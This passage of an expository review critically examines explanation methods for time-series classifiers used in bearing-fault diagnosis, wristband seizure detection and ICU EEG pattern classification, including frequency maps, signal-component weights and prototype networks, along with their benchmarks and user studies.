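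On faults that the engineer's rule could also detect, the convolutional network relied most on the fault frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Their performance on genuine damage followed the same order. The maps came from training recordings, on which the networks had performed almost identically, so they indicated which networks might perform worse on genuine damage when the training scores did not. For one genuine fault, the convolutional network's map peaked at the fault frequency. The fully connected network missed this fault, and its map highlighted several unrelated peaks.

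The evidence is limited, since three networks would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. All three networks also relied much less on the fault frequencies when the rule could not detect the fault. Some of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because the rule detects a fault when the peaks at those frequencies are large, and integrated gradients tends to give large components high scores. Still, the low scores suggest that the networks used other evidence for these faults, which could be either a real sign of damage that engineers overlook or a shortcut.

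The method cannot determine which, partly because it holds the ringing fixed. If a network recognises damage by the pitch of the ringing, the envelope map cannot show it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, a companion paper from 2023, instead simulates high-frequency ringing and uses it as a concept. The researchers look for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the ringing, so they can test whether moving in that direction makes a fault prediction more likely.

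### When the test bearing is an old acquaintance

A model can also take a shortcut by recognising individual bearings, and the Case Western data makes this easy. Each combination of fault type, size and position in the motor comes from one bearing, recorded under four loads. Researchers often split the data by load, which puts the same damaged bearings in both the training and test sets.

In *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset* (2022), Hendriks, Dumond and Knox exposed this weakness and proposed splitting the data by fault size instead. For example, a network might be trained on faults 0.007 inches wide and tested on faults of 0.014 and 0.021 inches, which come from other bearings. According to Vieira and colleagues, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when several groups tried stricter splits.

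The new split still allows some leakage. The dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, so their recordings appear in both the training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) also concludes that such splits greatly reduce leakage without eliminating it.

There is another possible reason for the fall in accuracy. Holding bearings back for testing leaves fewer for training, which could make the network worse. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and changed only the test set. The table shows AUROC averaged over the fault types:

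| Recordings | Network's input | Same bearings, different operating conditions | New bearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | Raw signal | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Case Western | Envelope spectrum | 0.998 | 0.639 |
| Paderborn | Raw signal | 0.848 | 0.542 |
| Paderborn | Envelope spectrum | 0.845 | 0.742 |

Each Case Western network trained on just three recordings, one for each fault type. It could hardly have learned what inner-ring faults have in common from one example, yet it performed perfectly on the same bearings under other loads.

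Some results don't fit this picture. Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy on the Paderborn data using different bearings for training and testing, and a few later studies also reported strong results, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce them.

The same team also compared networks with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were five simple statistics, such as the height of the largest swing, and the strength of the envelope at the known fault frequencies. These are the average AUROCs on new bearings over 100 different splits, after tuning:

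| Recordings | Random forest | Network, raw signal | Network, ordinary spectrum | Network, envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Paderborn | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| University of Ottawa | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

A random forest is too large to read, but engineers know what each of its inputs means. Using such inputs lowered accuracy on two datasets and raised it on the third. The network was much more accurate with the envelope spectrum than with the raw signal on the Case Western and Paderborn data, and only slightly less accurate on the Ottawa data. An importance map for that network would also show envelope frequencies directly. However, the results vary a lot between splits, with standard deviations of up to 0.20. The random forest also requires the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions.

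### What a map can reveal about a shortcut

A frequency map is good at exposing a shortcut that has its own frequency. Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to recordings of the spoken word "zero" but not to those of other digits, then trained a network on all the recordings. It was about 94% accurate, the same as a network trained on clean recordings, but it classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the speaker had said. The only visible difference between the two networks' time maps was that the noise-trained network's map marked the silence before and after the word. Its frequency map was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. If a 60 Hz hum were present only in recordings of faulty bearings, a frequency map could likewise expose a network's reliance on it.

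A bearing's identity is harder to detect because it can be hidden in the fault frequency. Suppose the envelope of one cracked bearing has a peak at 107 Hz and a second peak 60% as high at twice that frequency. A network might learn that this exact ratio of heights indicates a fault. Its map would highlight the two frequencies an engineer hopes to see, and the network would do well on Decker and colleagues' measures. But the map would not show what rule the network applies to those frequencies, and the network could miss a cracked bearing whose second peak is only 30% as high as its first.

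Vieira and colleagues found signs of memorization in the internal features of a network trained on three Case Western recordings. They examined the 15 features with the largest weights for each fault type. These had similar values whenever the recording came from the same bearing, even under another load, but inconsistent values in other bearings with inner-ring or outer-ring faults. On new bearings, the network's AUROC for outer-ring faults was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

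This analysis helps to explain why the network failed, but it required recordings from other bearings. A developer who has such recordings can find the failure more simply by testing the network on them. Without them, a convincing map does not prove that the network will work on another bearing.

The same doubt applies to the healthy bearings, because Decker and colleagues don't say whether the healthy recordings in their tests came from bearings that were also in the training data. If they did, recognising those bearings would help a network avoid false alarms, which could explain some of the high precision at the new speed.

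### Explanations for maintenance staff

*CS-SHAP* (2025) gives engineers more detail by calculating Shapley values for pairs of frequencies, each combining the pitch of the ringing with the rate at which it swells and fades. In the earlier example, its map could mark 3,000 Hz and 107 Hz together, whereas the envelope map shows only 107 Hz. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) offers a faster approximation. Two simpler methods, which mask or rescale parts of the signal, performed poorly on Case Western envelopes from healthy bearings and bearings with damaged balls.

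*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes a model that predicts the fault frequency along with the fault type, so that a maintenance engineer can compare the predicted frequency with the one from the formula. On the Paderborn data, the prediction was off by an average of 1.26 Hz for outer-ring faults, whose theoretical frequency is 76.32 Hz. For inner-ring faults, whose theoretical frequency is 123.68 Hz, the average error was 12.35 Hz, although half of the predictions were within 4.21 Hz.

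The close match for outer-ring faults may be weak evidence that the model measures the fault frequency. The model's windows last 16 milliseconds, and a 76 Hz fault causes an impact every 13 milliseconds, so each window contains only one or two impacts, which gives the model little to measure. Since each fault type has only one correct frequency in this test, the model could recognise the type from other features and output the matching frequency. Training on several speeds makes this shortcut less effective, because the correct frequency then changes with the speed.

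In *Explainable AI-driven quality and condition monitoring in smart manufacturing*, Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan (2026) applied several mapping methods to three manufacturing tasks. Two involved images of defects in castings and metal surfaces, and the third used sound to detect abnormal machines. They report that the explanations matched physically meaningful signs of defects and faults. They aimed to explain the models rather than compare performance, so the study does not show how explainability affects performance.

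None of these studies reports a test in which maintenance staff used the explanations to decide whether to replace a part. Such a test would have to include false alarms, because if a model outputs the usual frequency for whatever fault it predicts, that frequency will match the formula even when the bearing is healthy. The match may then make the engineer more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

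## Seizure detection from a wristband: explaining by signal components

Engineers can calculate the frequency at which a cracked bearing vibrates, but no formula gives the pulse or skin conductance of a person having a seizure. Kuschel and colleagues therefore explain their seizure detector using properties that clinicians already know, such as a raised heart rate. They keep a network trained on raw signals and describe each of its predictions in terms of these properties. They claim this gives readable explanations "without a performance-interpretability tradeoff".

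### Rewriting a signal without losing anything

The method depends on an *explanation space*, a reversible way of rewriting a signal. The frequency maps of bearing vibrations used one such space, with the inverse transform placed in front of the trained network. Rezaei and Liu extend this construction to any exactly reversible rewriting and any mapping method. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (2020) had already proposed much the same thing.

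Heart-rate readings of 70, 72 and 75 can be rewritten as a starting value of 70 and changes of +2 and +3. Adding the changes one at a time to the starting value restores the readings. The mean and standard deviation are not an explanation space, because they don't contain enough information to rebuild the readings.

Rezaei and Liu suggest five spaces. Two use frequencies, either over the whole window or in short stretches. A third represents the signal as changes between neighbouring readings, as in the heart-rate example. This helps with the baseline problem, because zero now means "no change". A fourth shifts the signal so that its lowest value is zero and stores the size of the shift. It suits signals such as a household's power consumption, where zero meant that nothing was switched on until subtracting the average moved that level.

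The fifth space represents the signal as a sum of components, such as a slow trend and a short zigzag. If $x=c_1+c_2$, raising $c_1$ slightly at some moment changes the input exactly as much as raising $c_2$ by the same amount, so both components get the same gradient map. Rezaei and Liu correct this by removing each component in turn and multiplying its map by the resulting drop in the network's confidence.

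Kuschel and colleagues replace the map with a single number for each component. They choose components that are each meaningful on their own, which they call *inherently interpretable components*. A doctor then reads "heart-rate level: 0.35" instead of looking at a highlighted stretch of heart rate.

### What the components are

Their wristband records four signals, which they split into eleven components:

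| Signal | Components |
|---|---|
| Heart rate | Level; variability |
| Skin conductance | Slow level; slow change; fast responses |
| Movement | Level, mostly gravity; ordinary activity; outlying movements |
| Skin temperature | Level; rises; falls |

Each "level" is the difference between the window's average and the average in the training data. The training average always stays in the signal, because otherwise removing every heart-rate component would leave a heart rate of zero, which never occurred in the training data.

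For skin conductance, standard software separates the slow part of the signal from the fast responses that follow events such as a fright. Kuschel and colleagues then divide the slow part further, so that

$$x_t=b+c_{\text{level}}+c_{\text{change},t}+c_{\text{fast},t}.$$

If the training average $b$ is 2 microsiemens and the slow part of a window rises from 6 to 8, its average is 7. The level component is therefore 5, and the change component runs from −1 to +1.

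Heart rate needs an extra step, because doctors measure its variability from the time between beats. A pulse of $x$ beats a minute corresponds to an interval of $60{,}000/x$ milliseconds, so 75 beats a minute gives 800 ms and 80 gives 750 ms. The level component is the average interval converted back to beats per minute. The variability component contains the differences between consecutive intervals, which is 50 ms in this example.

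The name "variability" is somewhat misleading. The split has to be reversible and the level component is a single value, so the differences must contain everything else about the signal. A smooth rise in pulse from 75 to 85 therefore counts as variability, although cardiologists normally use the word for beat-to-beat irregularity. The wristband also outputs heart rate only once a second, so the differences are not between individual heartbeats.

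### How the program finds the weights

Much as FLEXtime does with frequency bands, the program multiplies each component by a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and puts the signal back together. It then looks for the smallest weights that leave the network's output almost unchanged. With $d$ components, it minimizes

$$L=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i+25\cdot\max\big(0,\;|M(x')-M(x)|-0.01\big),$$

where $M$ is the network's output, $x$ is the original window and $x'$ is the rebuilt one. The first term is the average weight. The second is a penalty, which applies only when the output moves by more than 0.01.

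Suppose the network gives a window a seizure score of 0.95. At first all eleven weights are 1, so $L$ is 1. Setting the three temperature weights to 0 moves the score to 0.945, which is within the tolerance, and $L$ falls to 8/11, or 0.73. Halving the heart-rate level would reduce the average weight by another 0.05, but if that lowered the score to 0.90, it would add a penalty of 25 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 1, which outweighs the reduction. In practice the program adjusts all the weights together, in 200 small steps.

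One published example is a 30-second window from a person stepping up and down. Heart rate climbs from 75 to 85, skin conductance rises from about 6 to more than 8 microsiemens, and skin temperature stays near 34°C. The network correctly classifies the window as stepping. The slow conductance level gets a weight of 0.69, the heart-rate level 0.35, heart-rate variability 0.13, and temperature zero.

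The weight of 0.35 means that the network gives nearly the same output with only 35% of the rise in heart rate, not that heart rate supplies 35% of the evidence. If the training average were 70 and the window's average 80, a heart rate of 73.5 would be enough, provided that the other components kept their own weights. The weights have no sign, so a component that counts against the prediction can also get a high weight.

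A more serious problem arises when two components can replace each other. Suppose a network detects a seizure whenever the pulse or the movement is high, and both are high in one window. The program can remove the movement without changing the output, so it may give movement a weight of 0. A doctor could then conclude that movement doesn't affect the network's output, even though the movement in that window would have been enough for the network to detect a seizure.

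The components avoid one problem with importance maps because each component means the same thing in every window, so its weights can be averaged into a global explanation. Across all the rest and stepping windows, the average weight was 0.52 for heart-rate level and 0.14 for conductance level, so the published example was not typical.

### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 14 people wore the band for 7.5 minutes lying down and 7.5 minutes stepping, giving 420 windows of 30 seconds. Kuschel and colleagues left out the movement signal because it would have made the task trivial. They trained an LSTM on the remaining signals and tested it on two people at a time, excluding those people's recordings from the training set.

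The second experiment used recordings from 37 patients at Boston Children's Hospital who had 61 tonic–clonic seizures in total. In a tonic–clonic seizure, the body stiffens and then jerks rhythmically. For each seizure, the researchers chose a seizure-free stretch of the same length from the same patient, so half the data came from seizures. They cut the recordings into overlapping 60-second windows and trained a transformer, again keeping the test patients out of training.

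They compared these networks with two models that use computed inputs. One is a small network that receives the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each signal, with Shapley values as the explanation. The other is a linear model that receives the average of each component over the window, a simplified form of the concept bottleneck. These are the accuracies:

| Task | Network on raw signals | Small network on four statistics per signal | Linear model on averaged components |
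|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or stepping | 99.0% | 95.4% | 81.1% |
| Seizure or no seizure | 87.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different seizure results, 87.4% for the transformer and 83.4% for the small network, which would reduce the transformer's lead from 5.2 points to 4.0. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Because the explanations are post-hoc, the first column is the accuracy of ordinary networks. The table therefore shows how much accuracy these particular feature-based models lose compared with those networks. The value of the new method depends on whether its explanations are faithful and useful, which the table doesn't measure.

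### Do the weights match the network?

Kuschel and colleagues ran their replacement test on the components and on the small network's features. The table shows the share of predictions that changed class.

| What the researchers replaced | Rest or stepping, components | Rest or stepping, features | Seizures, components | Seizures, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 51.2% | 27.9% | 9.7% | 36.1% |
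| Top 2 | 52.0% | 29.5% | 16.4% | 41.0% |
| Top 3 | 50.2% | 55.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% |
| Top 6 | – | – | 38.2% | 46.7% |
| Everything unimportant | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0% | 6.3% |

In the rest and stepping task, replacing one component reduced the network to chance performance. About half the predictions changed, as would happen if the network classified every window the same way. The feature model needed three replacements, probably because its top three features overall were the minimum, mean and maximum heart rate, and any one of them still gives a good estimate of the pulse. A single component captures the heart rate information that the feature model spreads over those three features.

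The seizure results are harder to interpret. Replacing the top component changed fewer than one prediction in ten. Kuschel and colleagues suggest that the transformer is robust and uses several components together. This is plausible, since a seizure affects both movement and heart rate. But a poor ranking of the components would also produce low numbers, and they did not replace components at random for comparison. The feature model's higher numbers don't show which explanation is right, because they come from a different network.

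The algorithm almost guarantees the result in the bottom row, which looks like the method's best. The program gives a component a weight near zero only if the output barely changes without it, so removing such components can hardly change the predicted class, a guarantee that Shapley values lack.

### How large is the accuracy gap?

The claim that using features lowers accuracy depends on how good the features are, and both comparison models were weak. The four statistics capture neither the order of the readings nor their rhythm, although rhythmic jerking is typical of these seizures. By contrast, the simple sleep-staging models that were competitive with deep networks had 131 features per window, including many that describe frequencies.

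The linear model received even less information. By the paper's definition, the slow change in skin conductance always averages exactly zero, because the values above the window's mean cancel those below it. The paper still reports a weight for this input, so the software may have handled it differently.

The networks may also have had an advantage in testing. In the rest and stepping task, Kuschel and colleagues used data from the test participants to decide when to stop training. They also trained five versions of each network and kept the best. If five equally good networks happen to score 84%, 86%, 87%, 88% and 90% on the same people, the best score is three points above the average. Kuschel and colleagues do not say whether they trained and selected the comparison models in the same way.

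Other wristband studies have had mixed results. *Classification of 24-hour movement behaviors from wrist-worn accelerometer data* (Sameh, Rostami and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 151 adults to distinguish sleep, sitting, light activity and more vigorous activity. Three recurrent networks reached about 85% accuracy on raw signals, and a convolutional network about 80%. When given 104 features computed from the signals instead, the same four networks and six simpler models scored between 70% and 81%. Comparing the networks' scores on the two inputs suggests that the features lost some information, but the test set had only 15 people, and Sameh and colleagues call the raw-signal networks "only slightly better".

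For skin conductance, *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026) reports that learned features beat generic hand-computed ones in 14 of 15 experiments. *Can We Ditch Feature Engineering?* found a smaller difference in stress detection, with a macro F1 of 0.73 for its best network on raw signals and 0.69 in an earlier study that used features. The earlier study split its data differently, which could easily explain the gap.

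The study most comparable to the seizure experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *Detecting Diverse Seizure Types with Wrist-Worn Wearable Devices*, Faust, Cui and colleagues (2025) recorded 28 patients at the Mayo Clinic with the same model of wristband. They compared boosted trees with LSTMs, convolutional networks, transformers and a method that uses thousands of random filters. The trees received the average of each signal and several measures of its frequencies. They did best on tonic–clonic seizures, with an AUROC of 0.86, and no deep network came first for any of the six seizure types.

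This result is not conclusive either. Only 14 of the patients had tonic–clonic seizures, with 25 seizures in all, and Faust and colleagues chose the best of many combinations after seeing the test results. They also cite a study in which deep networks reached 0.97 on such seizures, using recordings from the ankle as well as the wrist. Deep networks may need more seizures than the Mayo Clinic data contained. Together, the wristband studies suggest that raw signals often give a few points more than generic features, but the 5.2-point loss in the seizure experiment is a poor estimate of the loss with good features.

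### Nobody asked a clinician

Kuschel and colleagues write that domain experts can assess the components intuitively, but no clinician, patient or caregiver judged the explanations in either experiment. The researchers compared the weights with the medical literature themselves and found that movement and heart rate ranked highest for seizures, as they had expected. They also have a commercial interest through pending patent applications on seizure forecasting and explainable seizure monitoring.

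Agreement with the literature is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the components from that literature. The program can only assign weight to components on its list. If a network detects rhythmic shaking at three jerks a second, the explanation will be "activity" or "outlying movements", which would fit any vigorous movement. Kuschel and colleagues recognise the risk of circular reasoning and recommend including components that seem irrelevant. They also suggest dividing activity into rhythmic and irregular movement.

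Skin temperature shows why it is useful to include components that seem irrelevant. No established sign of a seizure involves temperature at the wrist, yet the temperature level had an average weight of 0.13 in the seizure task. Kuschel and colleagues suspect a confounder, perhaps blankets covering the patients' wrists or the random choice of seizure-free stretches. The network may therefore have learned a shortcut, which the explanation made visible in terms anyone can understand. The paper doesn't report retraining the network without temperature, which would have been a useful check.

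### When almost every alarm is false

Half the windows in the seizure experiment came from seizures, whereas a wristband worn all day records almost none. This changes what an accuracy of 88% means. The paper does not report *sensitivity* (the share of seizure windows that the network detects) or *specificity* (the share of normal windows that it correctly leaves alone), so suppose that both are 88%. If one window in 1,000 contains a seizure, the share of alarms that are true is

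$$\frac{0.88\times0.001}{0.88\times0.001+0.12\times0.999}\approx0.7\%.$$

Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a seizure. The network finds 88 of them but also raises 11,988 false alarms. With one window a minute, the wearer would get about 173 false alarms a day.

Real seizures can be rarer still. Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, monitored 152 hospital patients for a total of 10,296 hours and recorded 66 convulsive seizures, averaging 85 seconds each. Seizures therefore took up about 1/6,600 of the monitored time. At that rate, only about one alarm in 900 would be true.

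A developer would not release a detector with these settings. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more seizures. The software can also merge neighbouring alarms into one. The detector that Onorati and colleagues tested found 65 of the 66 seizures, with an average of 0.83 false alarms a day. With one window a minute, that would be a specificity of about 99.94%, but only 15% of its alarms were true. With a stricter setting, it found 63 seizures and 36% of its alarms were true.

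That detector used 40 hand-designed features of movement and skin conductance. Its makers fixed every setting before the trial and did not train it on any of the test patients. Empatica, which sells the wristband, took part in the study, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the device based on the results. The trial did not compare the detector with a raw-signal network, but it shows that a detector built on such features can be good enough for clinical use.

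Accuracy on balanced data is a poor measure of how well a detector would work in practice. A raw-signal network can be five points more accurate than another model when both raise false alarms on more than a tenth of normal windows, and still be worse at the threshold people would use. Faust and colleagues trained on balanced data but tested on the patients' full recordings, where their best model for tonic–clonic seizures found 81% of the seizures and raised three false alarms an hour. They cite a review which found that patients expect a device to detect at least 90% of seizures, with false alarms ranging from one or two a week to one or two a month.

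Because most alarms are false, an explanation would be especially useful if it helped a caregiver recognise the false ones. The two seizure-task examples that Kuschel and colleagues publish suggest this would be difficult. In a real seizure, the pulse fell from over 120 to about 100 while the wrist shook violently, and heart rate and movement received the highest weights. In a false alarm, the pulse rose from 95 to 112 during milder movement, and the explanation again consisted of heart-rate level, heart-rate variability and two movement components. The only difference was that the movement level replaced ordinary activity, and a caregiver could hardly have concluded from this that the alarm was false.

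## Reading brain waves in intensive care: explaining by similar cases

A list of signal components did little to help a caregiver tell a false alarm from a real seizure. Another option is to show the user earlier recordings that the model treats as similar, with experts' labels. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a network that does this for patients in intensive care, ProtoPMed-EEG, in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*. It compares each new EEG recording with 45 stored recordings from real patients, called *prototypes*, and calculates its prediction from the similarities. Rudin, who wants developers to try interpretable models before black boxes, is one of the senior authors.

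### Six patterns that experts disagree about

About 20% of severely ill patients who have EEG monitoring because of altered mental status have seizures, and every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. Nearly 40% of monitored patients have patterns that resemble seizures. These can also be harmful if they last. Hospitals have too few specialists to watch all these recordings, so Barnett and colleagues wanted to help other staff classify them. The network distinguishes six classes:

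| Class | What the recording shows |
|---|---|
| Seizure | The electrical activity of a seizure |
| LPD (lateralized periodic discharges) | Sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals, on one side of the brain |
| GPD (generalized periodic discharges) | The same, on both sides |
| LRDA (lateralized rhythmic delta activity) | Slow, regular waves on one side |
| GRDA (generalized rhythmic delta activity) | The same, on both sides |
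| Other | Anything else, including normal activity |

The data came from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. A group of 124 raters labelled 50,697 samples. Each sample lasted 50 seconds, and the raters judged the middle ten. Two raters who saw the same sample agreed only 52% of the time on average. For one published example, eight raters chose LRDA, eight chose GRDA, seven chose "other", one chose LPD and one chose GPD. Barnett and colleagues counted the class with the most votes as correct, so their performance figures measure agreement with the raters' most common choice. They put all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

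### Comparing a new recording with stored ones

The first part of the network is a *feature extractor*, which turns the recording into a list of numbers. Barnett and colleagues took it from SPaRCNet, a black-box network for the same six classes, described by Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) in *Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*. Without its last layer, SPaRCNet turns ten seconds of EEG into 255 features. ProtoPMed-EEG applies it to five consecutive ten-second slices and joins the results into a list of 1,275 features.

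Each prototype is also a list of 1,275 features. The network treats both lists as arrows in a space with 1,275 dimensions and measures the angle $\theta_j$ between them. If $f(x)$ is the new recording's list and $p_j$ is the list of prototype $j$, their similarity is

$$s_j=\cos\theta_j=\frac{f(x)\cdot p_j}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}.$$

If each list had only two features, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling the first list to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because it depends only on the directions of the lists when drawn as arrows. Arrows pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular arrows have a similarity of 0.

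A linear layer then adds up the evidence for each class $c$:

$$z_c=\sum_{j=1}^{45}a_{j,c}\,s_j.$$

The weight $a_{j,c}$ is the prototype's *affinity* to the class. Resembling the prototype raises the class's score if the affinity is positive and lowers it if the affinity is negative. A final step converts the six scores into probabilities.

Thirty of the prototypes are single-class, five for each of the six classes. The other 15 are dual-class, one for each pair of classes, and represent recordings that lie between two patterns. Before training, each prototype has an affinity of 1 to its own class or classes and −1 to the rest.

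The appendices to the preprint *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describe the training. The software first adjusts only the prototypes. It then adjusts the whole network to predict correctly, place recordings near prototypes of their own class and keep the prototypes different from one another. At this stage a prototype is a list of numbers that may match no real EEG, so the software replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar of the 10,641 training recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. It then readjusts the affinities and repeats the cycle.

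The interface shows the user the three most similar prototypes and what each contributes to the predicted class. These are the figures for a recording that the network classified as LPD:

| Prototype | Similarity | Affinity to the predicted class | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

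Each contribution is the similarity times the affinity, apart from rounding, so 0.911 × 0.430 gives 0.392. The third prototype contributes the most even though it resembles the recording least, because its affinity to the class is higher. A user who looks only at the closest match could miss the strongest evidence. The three contributions are only part of the calculation, which multiplies each of 45 similarities by six affinities, giving 270 products.

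### A map of the network's features

The interface also includes a two-dimensional map on which each dot is a recording. A program called PaCMAP, designed to keep similar recordings close together, reduces the 1,275 features to two coordinates. Users can colour the dots by the experts' votes, the network's predictions or its uncertainty, and click on a dot to see the recording. A clinician can check whether a new recording lies deep inside the LPD region or near the border with the seizure region.

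Another version of the map arranges the dots by the network's class scores. Each class forms an arm, and dense paths connect the arms. Barnett and colleagues see these paths as support for the *ictal–interictal-injury continuum* hypothesis, which holds that seizures and seizure-like patterns lie along a spectrum. They argue that if the patterns were separate, they would form separate islands on the map.

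Noisy recordings could be a simpler explanation for the paths. Suppose two patterns are distinct in the brain but hard to tell apart in a noisy recording. Raters would split their votes, the network would learn to give such recordings intermediate scores, and the map would show a path between the two classes. The dual-class prototypes may also encourage paths, since they give the network an example between every pair of classes. They can't be the whole cause, because Jing and colleagues had found smooth transitions in a starfish-shaped map of SPaRCNet, which has no prototypes. But ProtoPMed-EEG started with SPaRCNet's features, so its map does not independently confirm SPaRCNet's.

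The map also has to distort some distances to fit the features into two dimensions. It is a post-hoc picture that the network doesn't use to make predictions, while the rest of the explanation comes from the network's calculation.

### Performance beside the black box

SPaRCNet is a strong baseline. *The present and future of seizure detection, prediction, and forecasting*, a 2024 review, calls it the current standard for detecting seizures with ordinary EEG in critical care. When Jing and colleagues compared it with 20 experts, its ROC curve lay above the results of 45% of them for seizures, 20% for LPD and 75% for LRDA.

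Barnett and colleagues compared the two networks on the same test patients. They report AUROC and *AUPRC*, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common a class is, and random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the class's share of the data.

| Class | AUROC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUROC, SPaRCNet | AUPRC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUPRC, SPaRCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
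| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| LPD | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| GPD | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| LRDA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GRDA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The interpretable network matches or beats the black box in every row. Seizures remain difficult for both. They make up only 1.5% of the test set, so an AUPRC of 0.25 is far better than guessing, but it still means many false alarms or many missed seizures.

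Barnett and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but this is doubtful because the 35,740 segments in their test set come from only 761 patients, and many are nearly copies of one another. The supplement to the SPaRCNet study, *Development of Expert-level Classification of Seizures and Other Highly Epileptiform Brain Activity* (2023), explains that experts labelled one segment from a stretch of unchanging activity, and software gave the same label to the rest. This turned 9,129 carefully labelled segments into 71,982, about half of which became the test set.

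Resampling by patient gives a fairer comparison. Barnett and colleagues drew random groups of 761 patients from the test set, allowing repeats, and compared the networks on each group. ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUROC in 77% of the groups and the higher average AUPRC in 93.6%. Both figures fall short of the 95% that researchers usually want before they call a difference significant, but Barnett and colleagues state that their findings held when they resampled by patient.

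Two differences between the networks, apart from the prototypes, could explain an improvement. ProtoPMed-EEG receives 50 seconds of EEG, while SPaRCNet receives 10, and the extra 40 seconds may show whether a pattern persists. ProtoPMed-EEG also starts from SPaRCNet's weights and then trains further, so it benefits from SPaRCNet's earlier training on more than 100,000 additional segments with less reliable labels.

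The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the article's. Developers who already have an accurate black box can apparently convert it into a prototype network without losing accuracy. The conversion took only four hours on two graphics processors. The experiment does not show that developers could have reached the same accuracy without first building the black box.

Barnett and colleagues also tested their network on 1,500 samples from 327 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and the average AUPRC from 0.74 to 0.61. The new data contained many more "other" recordings, but the researchers resampled it to match the original mix, so the mix probably doesn't explain the fall. Ten experts labelled the new data, compared with 124 raters for the original, so the majority votes may not be fully comparable. The researchers don't give SPaRCNet's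 scores for this hospital, so it is unclear whether using prototypes makes a network's performance fall more or less at a new hospital.

### Eight clinicians and 100 recordings

To test whether the system helps its users, Barnett and colleagues recruited clinical staff who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. The eight people who completed the study classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the system's help and once without. The order of the two sessions was random.

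Average accuracy rose from 47% without help to 71% with it. Every participant improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. They also agreed with each other more often (62% of the time, up from 47%) and took longer, averaging 32 seconds per sample, up from 25.

Practice may have contributed to the gain. The five people who worked without help first did an average of 27 points better with help, while the three who had help first did 20 points better with it. Practice can't explain the second group's gain, because their session with help came first. With so few people, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

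The larger problem is that the study compared assisted work only with unassisted work. During the assisted session, the screen showed the new recording, one similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions. Participants could have ignored the prototype and chosen the network's top prediction. The study had no condition like DARPA's, in which users see the recommendation but no explanation, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point gain came from the explanation.

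It would also help to know the network's own accuracy on these 100 samples, which the article does not report. If it were 85%, for example, a participant who copied every prediction would have scored higher than any of the eight did, and the explanations might have led people to reject correct advice.

The choice of samples may also have made the system look more useful than it would be in practice. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, in equal numbers from each class. This gave them reliable labels for scoring, but the network is probably more accurate on such clear cases than on ambiguous ones, where a doctor is more likely to want help. Seizures were also about ten times as common in the study as in the test set.

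The participants also didn't use the full interface. They saw one prototype instead of three, without affinities, contributions or the map, so the study doesn't show whether clinicians can understand how the scores are calculated. In a survey afterwards, all seven who replied said they would recommend the system to medical professionals who are learning to identify these patterns. One praised the probabilities, but another wrote that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg", which is a serious criticism because the system explains its predictions by showing similar cases.

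### Similar to the network or similar to a person?

Barnett and colleagues claim that their explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the network's decisions. This is correct for the last steps, because anyone who has the 45 similarities and all the affinities can recalculate the class scores exactly. Many post-hoc methods also find similar examples. But *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced this type of prototype network for photographs, points out that the model doesn't use those examples in its calculation, so they may not reflect how it reached its decision.

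The similarity score of 0.911 is still unexplained, though. It comes from a feature extractor with about 60 convolutional layers, which is as opaque as it was in SPaRCNet. Two recordings might score 0.911 because their sharp waves come at the same rate or because both patients were clenching their jaws, and a clinician who sees them side by side has to guess which. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps are interpretable and that clinicians must infer how much properties such as wave height and spacing matter.

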